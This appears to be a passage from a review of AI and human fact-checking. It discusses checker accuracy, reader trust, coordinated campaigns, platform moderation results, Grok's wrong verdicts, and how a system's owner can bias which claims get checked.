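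The two experiments are consistent if people tend to follow the checks they see. Someone who follows a checker completely becomes as accurate as the checker. A reader who would judge 65% of headlines correctly on their own becomes less accurate by following a checker that is right 52% of the time, and more accurate by following one that is right 80% of the time. Studies of AI fact-checks should therefore report how accurate the checks were. A result from 2023 shouldn't be used to predict how people will respond to the models of late 2026.

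The same caution applies to encouraging results for human fact-checking. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment with over 14,000 Americans in which warning labels on false headlines reduced belief in them by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%. But only false headlines carried labels, so the experiment measured the effect of a checker that never flags a true headline.

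*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI model about news items made people less likely to believe false ones, but gave them no lasting ability to tell true from false. If that is right, even people who get accurate help will need the checker again for the next rumour.

### Whom readers trust

Earlier studies differ on whether people trust AI fact-checkers more or less than human ones. McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, reports a Penn State experiment that offers an explanation. Mengqi Liao, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues showed 291 Americans six headlines in simulated posts, labeled as fact-checked by AI or by people. The label came with contradicting evidence, a warning about suspicious wording, or no explanation.

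On average, people trusted automated and human fact-checkers about equally. The researchers attribute this to two beliefs that offset each other: that machines are objective and accurate, and that they lack human judgement. A study that brings one of these beliefs to mind could find more trust in either kind of checker. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Participants trusted AI more to spot suspicious language, and people more to piece together evidence from several sources. That preference is a poor guide to which verdicts deserve trust, because classifiers that rely on wording can score well on a dataset without using any factual evidence, and searching many sources quickly is one of the main strengths of current AI agents. Participants also preferred any explanation to none, which is reasonable, but people often accept convincing explanations for wrong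 verdicts.

The system's name can also matter. In Renault and colleagues' experiment, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but Perplexity's name had no such effect. A short explanation may reduce this kind of problem. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites research in which people across the political spectrum trusted notes with context more than labels that said only that fact-checkers or other users had checked the post.

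### Campaigns made of separate posts

Checking claims one at a time cannot show whether the accounts that posted them are coordinated. A verdict depends only on the claim and the evidence, not on whether the accounts share an owner or a plan.

Suppose one company secretly runs 200 accounts, and each posts a true story about a different crime by an immigrant. A fact-checking system would label every story Supported, yet readers who see dozens of them may come to believe that immigrants commit most crimes. Now suppose 200 strangers each repeat a false rumour because it worries them. The system would label all 200 posts Refuted, although nobody coordinated them. Finding the company's campaign takes information about the accounts, and seeing what its stories leave out takes a comparison with overall crime figures.

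Moderating posts one by one can also fail to reduce misinformation overall. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) found that Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content during the pandemic, along with some pro-vaccine content, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined whole communities of accounts and found that vaccine-sceptical ones produced about 25% of tweets in its sample before Twitter began moderating the subject and about 60% by the end of 2022. The rise could have had other causes, including the arrival of the vaccines, and these communities were not necessarily coordinated. Still, a count of correctly removed tweets would have suggested that moderation was succeeding throughout this period.

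### Harm from the checkers themselves

A wrong verdict can hurt people directly. Glauser reports that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash. Breaking news is especially risky because people want answers before there is much reliable evidence. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok while AI-generated footage of fake strikes was circulating. If a chatbot calls such footage genuine, it gives the footage authority that an anonymous post would not.

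Publishing a good fact-check doesn't always stop chatbots from repeating the misinformation. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake content, and multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about it.

One system's mistakes can also reach far more people than one fact-checker's. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and opposite ratings to 13.6%. When the ratings were opposite, at least one bot must have given the person who asked a wrong rating, unless the claim was ambiguous.

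AI checks may also discourage people from doing their own. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how activity on Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok arrived on X, there were significantly fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes than projected, though other changes at the time could be partly responsible. If Grok is drawing people away, its answers need to be better than the notes they replace. Glauser reports that Renault and colleagues found the two bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts considered misleading on Community Notes.

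The biased owner of a fact-checking system can do harm even when every verdict is correct. Suppose two parties each make 100 false claims, and a platform's system checks 90 from one party and 10 from the other. Every Refuted label is correct, but readers will think one party lies nine times as often. The owner can also choose which sources count as evidence or how much proof a claim needs, and few users would notice. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn about owners who remove true statements, but that is only the crudest form of this bias. People can also deliberately mislead automated fact-checkers, so a verdict deserves extra scrutiny when someone stands to gain from it.

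Uneven results alone do not prove bias. Grok and Perplexity both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, even though Grok's owner is not known for favouring Democrats. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and ordinary users found the same pattern. To tell bias from a real difference in accuracy, outsiders would need to see the claims a system skipped as well as those it checked, and judge a random sample of both.
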